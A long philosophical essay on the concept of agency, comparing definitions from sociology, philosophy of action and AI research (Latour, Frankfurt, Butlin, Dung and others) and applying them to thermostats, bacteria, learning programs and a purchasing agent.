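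The reply to Taylor seems right. Acid has causal powers whether or not it has choices. Ferrero does not deny this, but he needs a word for what a hummingbird drinking from a flower has and vinegar lacks. Alvarez and Hyman can call the bird and the vinegar agents, and a human being an intentional agent as well, but this leaves the bird in the same group as the vinegar unless they add something about goals. They also acknowledge, in a note quoting the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that it can be hard to say which inanimate thing is the agent of a change. Kenny still finds natural agency wherever there are natural kinds of stuff.

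### Latour's speed bumps

The French sociologist Bruno Latour defined an actor even more broadly, as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. To find out whether something qualifies, one compares what happens with it and without it. If drivers slow down on a street with a speed bump and go faster once the council removes it, the speed bump is an actor. So are kettles, shopping lists and remote controls. Latour thought that things can also allow, encourage, suggest or forbid actions, and that there are many degrees between fully causing an action and playing no part in it, so the bump can be an actor without determining what drivers do.

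A definition that counts anything that makes a difference as an agent covers cases that Alvarez and Hyman's may not, because theirs requires an agent to exercise a power. Acid works directly on zinc, but a speed bump can slow a car without touching it, because a careful driver sees the bump and brakes before she reaches it. The bump has certainly made a difference, but it is doubtful whether it has exercised a power to slow her car.

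Latour wanted to explain why some people keep power over others for so long. He complained that sociologists attributed this to "social forces" or "social ties" without explaining what makes the ties last. Baboons have little besides social skills, and the primatologist Shirley Strum found that they have to keep renewing their alliances by grooming and exchanging favours. Humans also have locks, walls and account books, which keep working when nobody is attending to them. A sociologist who studies only what people do intentionally will overlook these objects and may credit "society" with the strength they provide.

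Latour and his colleagues called their approach actor-network theory (ANT). Edwin Sayes, quoted in a review on the sociology website The Society Pages, describes the theory's "minimal conception of agency", which he separates from intentionality and free will. Latour evidently thought this was fair, since *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), a post on his website, calls Sayes's article "very balanced".

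The main objection is that Latour's vocabulary hides a distinction that sociologists need. Hornborg (2017), in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, argues that researchers can expose exploitative power relations only if they distinguish subjects from objects and sentient things from non-sentient ones. Suppose a landowner puts up a fence that keeps villagers off their former pasture. If a sociologist lists both the owner and the fence as actors, readers may find it harder to see who is exploiting whom. *What has become of critique?* is more sympathetic to actor-network theory and recommends its precision to other sociologists, but argues that Latour and his allies were too quick to give up criticism of society for value-neutral description.

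Latour could answer that he never said the fence was like its owner in other respects, and that we have to notice the fence to understand how the owner keeps the land. That is a good reason to study fences but a weaker reason to call them actors, because comparing what happens with and without a thing shows only that it has consequences. A sociologist who used Hornborg's word could record everything Latour noticed about the speed bump and still keep "agency" for the council.

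### Sensors and effectors

Two hundred colleges and universities were using Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, according to Franklin and Graesser. The book defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, which later editions call actuators. A robot might have a camera for a sensor and wheels for effectors. A program might take in keystrokes and put text on a screen.

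Russell and Norvig deliberately made their definition easier to meet by including the words "can be viewed as". They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", and were not trying to divide the world into agents and everything else. We can therefore ask what engineers can do with a definition that does not mention minds.

Defining agents by input and output has the advantage of not favouring any particular design. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that AI researchers often reserved the word "agent" for "high-level" systems, which work with symbols and perhaps reason by explicit logic. This condition excludes thermostats, but it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without such reasoning. For this reason, Wooldridge and Jennings's 1994 survey rejected the condition as a way of classifying agents. With an input-output definition, engineers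 can give one of Brooks's robots and a logical planner the same task and see which does better, without first deciding whether either thinks.

The definition also gives designers a convenient way to think about complicated software. In his lecture slides, Wooldridge compares simple agents to assistants that go away and carry out a task, and calls the idea "a useful computational metaphor and abstraction tool". Some designers prefer to treat every component of a system as an agent, however simple, because they then don't have to argue about which components qualify.

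Engineers can even define good performance without mentioning minds. Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if it acts to achieve the best expected outcome. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, connect this idea with the Bellman equation, which economists use to study choices over time and AI researchers use in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward:

*V*(*x*) = max over *a* of [*F*(*x*, *a*) + *βV*(*T*(*x*, *a*))]

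Here *x* is the current state, *F*(*x*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking action *a*, and *T*(*x*, *a*) is the state that follows. The number *β* determines how much later rewards count, and *V* is the value of a state if one acts as well as possible from then on. A heating controller can obey the equation without wanting anyone to be comfortable. For example, it might burn fuel now, which slightly lowers its immediate reward, because the room will be comfortable in an hour.

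Benthall and Clark warn that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation. They add that developers already train chatbots to produce answers users approve of, so by this criterion chatbots were agents before they had tools. The mathematics does little to narrow down what counts as an agent, though it does make "rational" more precise.

### Software with beliefs and intentions

Wooldridge and Jennings began their 1994 survey by considering whether agents are simply things that act autonomously and rationally. They found that one could describe even a transistor, little more than an electronic switch, this way. They also had trouble with the notion of action. When Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Ferdinand in 1914, did he pull a trigger, fire a gun, kill a man or start a war? Davidson would say that Princip moved his finger and that the rest are further descriptions of the same action.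 But Wooldridge and Jennings thought the idea of a primitive action was philosophically suspect, and they gave up on defining agents by what they do.

A year later Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Even the weak notion is stricter than the textbook definition, since it requires a program to communicate and take the initiative. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature but does not communicate with other agents in any language.

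A system is an agent in the stronger sense if its designers either describe it or build it using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention. Shoham showed that one can consistently describe even a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Wooldridge and Jennings agree with him that this is pointless, because we already have a simpler explanation of how the switch works. They conclude that an agent is a system that people can most conveniently describe in terms of beliefs, desires and the like. But which description is most convenient depends partly on what one knows, so a program might be an agent for its users but not for the engineer who wrote it.

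Engineers who build belief-desire-intention software put these concepts into the program. They borrowed much of their vocabulary from Bratman, who held that intentions commit us to plans. The program keeps a record of how things stand (its "beliefs"), the goals it might pursue (its "desires") and the plans it is currently committed to (its "intentions"). Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver linen to the third floor and recharge. It adopts a plan to take the lift and deliver the linen first. It then works out the next steps and ignores options that conflict with the plan, instead of comparing all its goals again at every corner. If it detects that the lift is broken, it drops the plan and chooses another.

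Bratman's idea is useful here because a machine, like a person, has limited time to decide what to do. A program that reconsidered everything whenever something changed might never deliver the linen. But labeling a data record "belief" does not show that the robot believes anything. The engineers borrowed a structure from a theory of intentional agency, and it works whether or not the theory is true of the robot.

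### Is a spell checker an agent?

Franklin and Graesser point out that the textbook definition makes every program an agent if an environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and if sensing and acting are just taking in input and producing output. A payroll program would then be an agent, because it reads the hours that people have worked and prints their cheques.

They therefore proposed a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda can be its own even if a designer put it there. A payroll program does not qualify because its cheques do not normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody runs it again.

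A thermostat meets both definitions, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it later reads. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes, and they also count bacteria as agents. But if someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat's switching no longer affects the room. It then seems to stop being an agent by their definition, although nothing inside it has changed.

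A spell checker run on a finished letter meets the textbook definition of an agent if we treat the letter as its environment. Franklin and Graesser say it is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but they think a spell checker that corrects mistakes as someone types might well be one. The two programs could use the same dictionary and make the same corrections. Franklin and Graesser distinguish them by how they are connected to the text, and conclude that a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent.

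A *spam filter* is harder to classify. It reads each message and moves some to a junk folder, which is enough for the textbook definition, and it runs continuously, unlike the payroll program. Whether it passes the test of affecting what it reads later depends on how much of the world its environment includes. If the environment is only a queue of incoming messages, the filter fails, because its sorting doesn't change which message arrives next. If the environment includes the owner of the inbox, she may move a message out of the junk folder, and many filters use such corrections as new input. If it includes the senders, they may reword their advertisements to get past the filter. This difficulty also affects formal tests of agency.

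Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe a similar program in their teaching slides, called biff, which watches for incoming email and alerts the user. They class it as a trivial agent because the decisions it makes are trivial. This seems a sensible way to treat the spam filter too. Franklin and Graesser say that their own class of agents is too large to be very useful without further requirements, such as the ability to learn or to plan.

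### A proposal to start again

By 2025, some computer scientists thought the word "agent" had become a hindrance. Bent describes two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are systems trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. A test designed for one kind of agent may not measure anything of interest in the other, and Bent argues that developers of competing tests make different assumptions about what an agent is. This makes results hard to compare or reproduce. The confusion can then spread to journalists and policymakers.

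Bent's remedy has two stages. A system must first meet three minimum requirements:

1. It has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
2. It pursues goals through several steps of planning and execution, and adapts them to circumstances.
3. It keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Researchers then rate each qualifying system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: how well it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how coherently it operates over time, how much it learns, and how far it can run without guidance. Bent's example of a modest agent is a robot vacuum cleaner. It plans a little to find its way around and return to its charger, keeps a map, and can run on its own for long periods. But it cannot improve with experience, so learning is its weakest dimension.

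The minimum requirements exclude most of the doubtful cases. A simple thermostat and a spell checker do not plan, and Bent explicitly rules out simple chatbots and basic classification programs. A spam filter is a classification program, so it seems to be excluded too. Yet Bent's example of threshold-level learning is a program that classifies documents and is periodically retrained, which describes many spam filters. Bent also excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they do not learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements and the vacuum cleaner does not learn either. Bent allows that two systems of similar design can fall on different sides of the line because of details in how people build and use them. Even so, Bent's line does not look much sharper than Franklin and Graesser's.

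The dimensions seem more useful than the minimum. Bent asks researchers to state which dimensions their work concerns and to what degree, which they could do without agreeing on the minimum for agency. Saying that a system plans over many steps but does not learn tells a reader more than calling it an "agent". Bent admits that the ratings are only qualitative so far and that researchers still need good ways to measure the dimensions.

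Benthall and Clark agree that the industry has weakened the word's meaning, but they respond by defining what companies are selling. They define "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software in which an application acts in several steps within a business's own processes. A robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown creatures would not be agentic AI on their definition, because it is not part of a business process. The same robot would probably rank among the more advanced agents on Bent's dimensions.

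## Can something be an agent without beliefs and intentions?

A spider crossing its web is doing something, but few people would say that it has reasons for where it puts its legs. Philosophers who want to count the spider as an agent, but not the acid that dissolves metal, need a criterion stricter than causing a change and looser than acting for a reason. Some look at how a creature controls its movements, others at how it keeps itself alive or how it learned to behave as it does. The choice matters for AI because the approach based on staying alive counts bacteria as agents and excludes game-playing programs, while the one based on learning seems to do the reverse.

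### Guiding a movement

Davidson explained actions by what causes them. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever its earlier causes. Actions belong to a broader class of behaviour that Frankfurt calls *purposive*. As Carter explains in an essay on the article, behaviour is purposive when adjustments to its course compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. When the light fades, a woman's pupils dilate. This is purposive behaviour, but it is not her action because she does not guide it.

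Guiding a movement may take no effort. Carter retells an example in which a driver lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. Ferrero gives a similar example of a freewheeling cyclist.

Frankfurt's idea also accounts for Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man makes his grip loosen. The climber is not guiding his hand, so on Frankfurt's view the loosening is not an action. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to causal theories of action, which have struggled with such cases.

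Frankfurt uses the example of a spider to argue that guidance does not require a human mind. A spider may walk across its web, or it may lie curled up while something else moves it along the same path. Frankfurt says that these two cases differ in the same way that a man raising his arm differs from his arm going up in a spasm. If so, we can't explain the difference by abilities that people have and spiders lack. Intentions and reasons might still explain what is special about human action, but they would not explain action in general.

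One can resist this argument in two ways. First, one can question whether spiders lack intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that they do, and refers to research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Second, one can deny that the two contrasts are the same. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the spider's walking as purposeful activity at a level below intentional action. Davidson's followers could accept this without calling the spider an agent, but they would then need another word for what the spider is doing, and it is hard to see what they would gain by avoiding "agent".

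A more serious problem is that Frankfurt defines action by the *agent's* guidance, so he needs to distinguish a creature that guides a movement from a mechanism that adjusts one. The woman's pupils compensate for interference, and so does a thermostat when somebody opens a window. Later philosophers have used his idea to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions without treating mental states as causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions problematic and recommends Anscombe's approach instead. Anyone who applies Frankfurt's idea to a machine first has to say what would make the machine a guide and not just a mechanism.

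### Three conditions and a bacterium

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of minimal agency can be read as an answer to this question. They propose three conditions that they consider jointly sufficient for agency. A bacterium swimming towards sugar in a drop of water shows how each condition works.

- *Individuality.* An agent must set itself apart from its environment. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why it is not enough for an observer to draw the boundary: we would then need to know what makes the observer an individual, and so on without end. The bacterium takes in material and uses it to build and repair its own membrane, so it produces the boundary between itself and the water.
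- *Interactional asymmetry.* An agent must be the source of some of its dealings with the environment. When a current carries the bacterium along, the water does the work. When the bacterium swims, it spends its own energy and changes which chemicals it meets.
- *Normativity.* An agent must regulate these dealings by norms that it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail. If the bacterium swims away from the sugar and into a poison, it may no longer be able to repair itself, and it dies. This is a failure for the bacterium whether or not anybody is watching. Nothing comparable happens to a raindrop that runs down one side of a window and not the other.

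None of these conditions mentions a belief. They also explain why pupils are not agents: a pupil does not maintain itself, and it adjusts for the sake of the animal to which it belongs. (Other researchers argue that whether a system meets conditions like these depends on the frame of reference one chooses, which matters for attempts to test for agency.)

### Whose goal is it?

Longin thinks that every AI system meets the three conditions. Barandiaran has always been more sceptical, and he repeated his doubts at the Montreal symposium in May 2026. Facal paraphrases him as saying that large language models lack the self-maintaining organisation of living things, and that present AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency.

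Longin argues that AI systems meet each condition. They have individuality because we can tell their hardware or software from their surroundings, and because a system programmed to interact with an environment must be able to distinguish itself from that environment. They have interactional asymmetry because they use computational resources to change things. The normativity condition holds "trivially", because programmers give every such system a goal, such as making fewer errors or earning more reward.

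The first two arguments seem too quick. A payroll program reads a file and prints cheques without representing any difference between itself and the file, and a light bulb also uses energy to change its surroundings. But the main disagreement concerns the third condition. Longin describes a minimal agent's norms as ones that the system generates, but then accepts goals that a programmer supplied. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says that AI systems lack intentional states because their representations come from human developers rather than from the systems themselves. It is not obvious why he applies this requirement to representations but not to goals.

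At the symposium, Clémence Bergerot applied much the same three conditions to systems that learn from rewards, and took a position between Longin's and Barandiaran's. According to Facal, she found rudimentary forms of all three, but designers specify the systems' goals and decide what counts as part of the system. She also considered "empowerment", a measure of how much control a system has over its environment. A high score would strengthen the case for asymmetry, but empowerment doesn't measure whether a system pursues a goal.

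If calling a goal a system's own means that nobody and nothing else put it there, then hardly anyone owns a goal. Evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards sugar, and parents and teachers give children many of their aims. Jeff Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing.

Barandiaran may instead mean that the system has something at stake. The bacterium falls apart if it fails often enough. A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to reach its charger stops moving, but it doesn't decay, and its owner can carry it to the charger next week. This difference is real and doesn't depend on where the goal came from. On this reading, a future machine that had to keep rebuilding itself could also count as an agent. But having something at stake best explains why things can go well or badly for the bacterium,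 and it is less clear that it explains the ability to act. A chess program searches for a way round its opponent's defences although losing does it no harm, and a person can act for the sake of something that will kill him.

### Learning from what one's states indicate

A goal or a way of behaving might also become a system's own because the system learned it. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent needs control, and that it has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. He thinks agents acquire such mechanisms by trying things out and finding which succeed. He says that his readers were not yet agents at birth.

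Räz illustrates this with a simple learning program. In one game, an attacker displays an arrow before moving left or right, and the program has to block the attacker by moving the same way. The program starts with no information about what the arrows indicate. It selects a movement by following connections in a network, each with a certain probability, and it strengthens the connections that led to successful blocks. Nothing in the network represents a reason or an intention. Yet the designers have handed over some control, because they did not decide what the program would do when shown a left arrow.

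Fred Dretske had developed an influential account of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks it into three conditions. An output of a system is an action if it results from an arrangement in which

1. an inner state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment,
2. the system has learned to produce this kind of output when it is in that state, and
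3. it learned to do so partly because of the correlation.

In Dretske's example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates a red pellet. Dretske is willing to say that the bird "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it, so his account still includes beliefs. But the bird can have these beliefs without language or the idea of being mistaken, both of which Davidson requires.

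The learning condition excludes the thermostat. Its inner state correlates with the temperature and switches on the heating, but an engineer set this up. The condition also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because evolution set that up. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin admits that there is more to say, but grants Dretske the point. Dretske concluded in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier written about artificial networks that learn.

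### Pandas and treasure chests

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. After training, certain patterns of activity inside it correlate with pictures of pandas and make it assign a high probability to "panda". It learned to respond this way because of the correlation. So Dretske's conditions seem to make AlexNet an agent, although it only labels pictures. Butlin compares it with the heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly but is not an agent.

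To explain what AlexNet lacks, he compares two ways of training a system. AlexNet's developers used *supervised learning*. They showed the network a picture, let it assign its probabilities, and gave it the correct label. An algorithm then adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to make the right answer a little more likely, and the process continued with another picture. The feedback consisted of the correct answer, and the network's own answer had no effect on which picture came next.

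In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a number, the reward, after each thing it does, but nobody tells it what it should have done. Its output also affects the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. A move that earned nothing at once could still be necessary for a high score later, so the system had to credit earlier moves for later points.

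It did this by keeping an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move, the system corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new state *s′*. The number *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, as *β* does in the Bellman equation.

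Suppose a game offers a choice between a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the round, and a door, which is worth nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and for simplicity the system corrects each estimate by the whole error. The first time it tries the door, the error is zero, so its estimate for the door stays at zero. Then it opens the chest, where the error is 10, and raises its estimate for the chest to 10. The next time it tries the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on it rates the door at 9 and the coin at 1, so it prefers the door, although the door itself has never earned it a point.

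Butlin says that the system has learned to go through the door for its *instrumental value*, meaning what it contributes to later rewards. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if, at least some of the time, it responds differently to different inputs because of a process that

- includes learning, and
- is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process serves to bring about more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

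On Butlin's view, a system of this kind has a goal, not just parts with functions. We can explain why it went through the door by what going through such doors tends to achieve for the whole system.

Butlin names spam filters among the systems that do not qualify. Whether a filter's sorting affects what it reads later depends on how one defines its environment, but for Butlin this does not matter if the filter learned only from labelled examples. Any effect its decisions have on later messages is not why it learned to make them.

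On this account, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is normally not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A program that plans a route with a map its programmer supplied is not an agent either, because it has not learned anything. But a trained game-playing system remains an agent after engineers stop it from learning, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

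Language models trained only to predict the next word also fail the test. When such a model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But during training its predictions did not affect its next input, so it could not learn to exploit such effects. Butlin notes that developers sometimes train these models further with reinforcement learning, and his claim that they fail the test does not extend to the resulting models.

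### Two systems that behave alike

The hardest case for Butlin is a mimic. Once a system has learned to play a game by reinforcement learning, engineers can record what it does in each state and use supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. If the copy is good enough, both systems go through the door and open the chest. Butlin says only the original is an agent. The original goes through the door because of the instrumental value of doing so, but that value explains the mimic's behaviour only through its effect on the mimic's training data.

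Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. The replica would not be an agent at first because it has no history of learning. Many people will think this is a reason to reject the account. One could say instead that agency depends on what is happening in a system now. Butlin replies that AlexNet and the Atari player do little reasoning at the moment they respond, so it would be hard to distinguish them on such an account.

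This is a fair point, but it is persuasive only if we are already sure that the two differ in agency. Someone might suspect that the Atari player, once it has stopped learning, is just another trained reflex. Butlin's distinction does seem to identify something important about how the two came to behave as they do. For instance, we can use it to predict which kind of training will tend to produce systems that accept a loss now for a gain later. But if the copy is exact, a person would have no reason to play differently against the mimic than against the original.

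Butlin and Barandiaran also appear to reach opposite results about simple cases. The bacterium meets Barandiaran's conditions because it maintains itself, but if its swimming is entirely inherited, it fails Butlin's because it has not learned anything. The Atari player passes Butlin's test but fails Barandiaran's because it has no life to maintain. Butlin says he is setting the biological accounts aside and that someone still needs to test his proposal on living things. He would count it in his favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

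### From looking ahead to having a reason

The Atari player assigns a high value to going through a door, but it does not predict what will happen when it does. Other reinforcement learners build a model of their environment and use it to look ahead. One of Butlin's examples, an algorithm called R-Max, keeps a table of the state expected after each action and another of the reward expected in each state. Before it acts, it works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and starts on the best one.

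In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that such systems can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. This closely parallels Davidson's primary reason. The table of rewards functions partly as a pro attitude, and the table of expected states functions partly as a belief that the action will serve it. If the parallel holds, engineers could turn a minimal agent into something like an intentional agent by adding a model and a search.

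In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung objects that this is too generous. He thinks Butlin has described what psychologists call *goal-directed control*, which means choosing actions by working out the value of their outcomes. They contrast it with habitual control, in which an animal has learned the value of the action itself, as the Atari player has. Parts of the human brain that control movement may also calculate outcomes, but the person cannot reflect on these calculations or become conscious of them, and we wouldn't call them the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system needs beliefs to have reasons, and may also need to be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

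The example of the brain shows that predicting outcomes is not always enough. But Dung's remedy comes close to requiring reflective agency, and one can hold a lower standard. Ferrero allows that a dog may have reasons for chasing someone even though it doesn't recognise them as reasons. R-Max's predictions also determine what the whole system does, whereas the brain's motor calculations control only part of what a person does. Butlin's claim seems defensible if it concerns the kind of reasons a dog can have, rather than the kind people can ask each other to give as justification.

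### Agency by degrees

Because of disagreements like these, several philosophers have stopped looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. Longin places kinds of agency on a scale from minimal to intentional, with further sets of criteria in between. For the middle he suggests a "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children and apes can keep track of what others believe without having the concept of belief. A system at this level could work out which goal another's movements are directed at. It could also register where someone encountered an object, and expect that person to act as if the object were still there even if it has since moved.

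Longin thinks few AI systems would qualify. Even belief-desire-intention software, which keeps records of the world and pursues goals, does not attribute goals to what it observes. But theory of mind is a puzzling measure of agency, because it concerns understanding others more than acting. A solitary animal might be very good at getting what it wants and have no use for it. A single scale also cannot rank a machine with rich beliefs and desires but no metabolism, which would meet the criteria at the top and fail Barandiaran's at the bottom.

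Dung replaces the scale with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can be high on one and low on another, and its position on all five is its *agency profile*. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, are low on efficacy and high on everything else. Dung says one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher than the other on some dimension, there may be no answer to which has more agency.

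Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, also describe agents by profiles, but they use seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, oneself and the behaviour available
2. having goals and using resources to pursue them
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviour
4. selecting and starting behaviour on that basis
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
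6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all of this without outside control

Their low-profile examples are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and the vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is not usually considered an agent because it takes no actions beyond making predictions.

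Chai and Railton take a middle position on whether an agent's goals must be its own. They observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which can choose only the steps and sub-goals. They do not treat this as a reason to avoid the word "agent", but they note that animals and humans are more flexible because they can also change their final goals.

### A profile of the purchasing program

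The program that ordered 400 chairs can serve as an example. Suppose that it contains a language model that developers also trained by reinforcement on tasks with many steps. It checks a firm's furniture every morning without a prompt and orders replacements without anybody's approval, but learns nothing from one day to the next. On Dung's dimensions, its profile might look like this:

| Dimension | What counts towards it | The purchasing program |
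|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite obstacles; at a high level, comparing the value of outcomes | At least minimal: if one supplier has no chairs, it tries another |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt; at a high level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | At least minimal: it starts by itself, but its learning ended with its training |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low or middling: it acts through websites, and people deliver the chairs |
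| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value; at a high level, coherent plans over long periods | At least minimal: it has learned to gather prices before ordering |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Disputed, as it is for language models generally |

The profile is more informative than the label "agent". The firm can see from it that the program will keep looking for chairs when the first attempt fails, but will not learn from yesterday's mistake. Some ratings require knowing how developers built and trained the program, since its behaviour alone might not show whether it compares outcomes or follows habits.

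The efficacy rating looks odd because Dung reserves the highest level for systems that act on the physical world without human assistance. A robot that can carry one chair may therefore rate higher than a program that can buy 400, although someone worried about the firm's bank balance would rate the program higher. Chai and Railton's seven capacities would not correct this because they include no separate measure of a system's effect on the world. They would show the program's failure to learn more clearly, since they list learning as a separate capacity, whereas Dung treats it under autonomy and planning.

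### What a profile leaves open

Dung still answers the yes-or-no question for some systems. He says that a system is not an agent if it lacks even minimal goal-directedness. Following Dennett, he holds that a system has goals if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria and chess programs pass this test, but a pocket calculator fails because saying that it wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our understanding of it.

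Barandiaran would reject this test because it ignores whether anything is at stake for the system. Butlin would object for a different reason. He denies that training a model to predict text gives it any goals, whereas Dung thinks that we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. The three could agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it scores zero on the first dimension. Dung also assumes that artificial agents are possible, on the ground that a theory that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ. This is sensible for his purposes, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept that such agents are possible.

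So grading leaves open the question of what makes something an agent at all, though often this does no harm. At the Montreal symposium, according to Facal, Sebo recommended asking which capacities matter for the issue at hand, and the ethicist Dominic Martin wanted debates to begin with practical questions, such as who is responsible. A firm deciding whether to give the purchasing program a credit card needs to know how far ahead the program plans and whether anyone checks its orders. Dung uses his dimensions in a similar way when he discusses which AI systems might seek power. None of this requires deciding whether the program's goals are its own. But a high score for planning doesn't show whether anything can go well or badly for the program itself.

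## Can a test tell agents from other systems?

Dung relies on Dennett to decide which systems have goals. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea, or something close to it, into a test that engineers could run. Their tests give different results even for machines as simple as a thermostat, partly because they measure different things and partly because someone first has to decide what the system is and what its goal might be.

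### The intentional stance

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises three ways Dennett described of predicting what a system will do. Someone who adopts the *physical stance* towards a chess computer works out its next move from the state of its circuits. Someone who adopts the *design stance* relies on how its programmers meant it to work. The computer's opponent usually adopts the *intentional stance*. She assumes that it wants to win and that it believes her queen is undefended, so she expects it to take the queen. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

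The thermostat is the standard hard case because the intentional stance works on it but adds almost nothing. If we suppose that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18, we correctly predict that it will switch the heating on. We get the same prediction from knowing that it closes a switch below 20 degrees. We can even say that a rock on a hillside wants to reach the bottom. Dennett's criterion gives us a reason to speak this way about the chess computer and little reason to speak this way about the rock, but it does not specify how useful the description has to be for a system to count as an agent.

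Realists about the mind object that successfully predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it does not show that it has them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that we can predict what animals do by attributing intentions to them without establishing that they have any. Several attributions may also work equally well. We might predict a mouse's path by supposing that it wants cheese, or that it wants to stop being hungry. For Davidson, a reason is a cause of the action, so there is a fact about which desire moved the mouse, if it has desires at all. As Rajcic and Søgaard present Dennett's view, a reason is the best explanation anyone could give.

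Davidson's heat-seeking missile illustrates the same objection, because an observer can predict its path from a desire it does not have. A follower of Dennett can ask what further fact the realist is looking for. If it is a cause inside the system, watching the system is not enough, and we have to experiment on it or look inside.

### Rewiring the heater

A rock may block a pipe perfectly because it happens to be exactly the right size, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this contrast to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

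They illustrate the test with a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. By trying to go right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The experimenters then change one thing at a time and let the mouse learn from repeated trials:

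1. They put the cheese mostly on the left. The mouse should now try to go left.
2. They put the cheese back and make the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips. Trying to go right now usually takes it left, so it should again try to go left.
3. They cut the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets any cheese. Changes to the ice should no longer make any difference to what it does.

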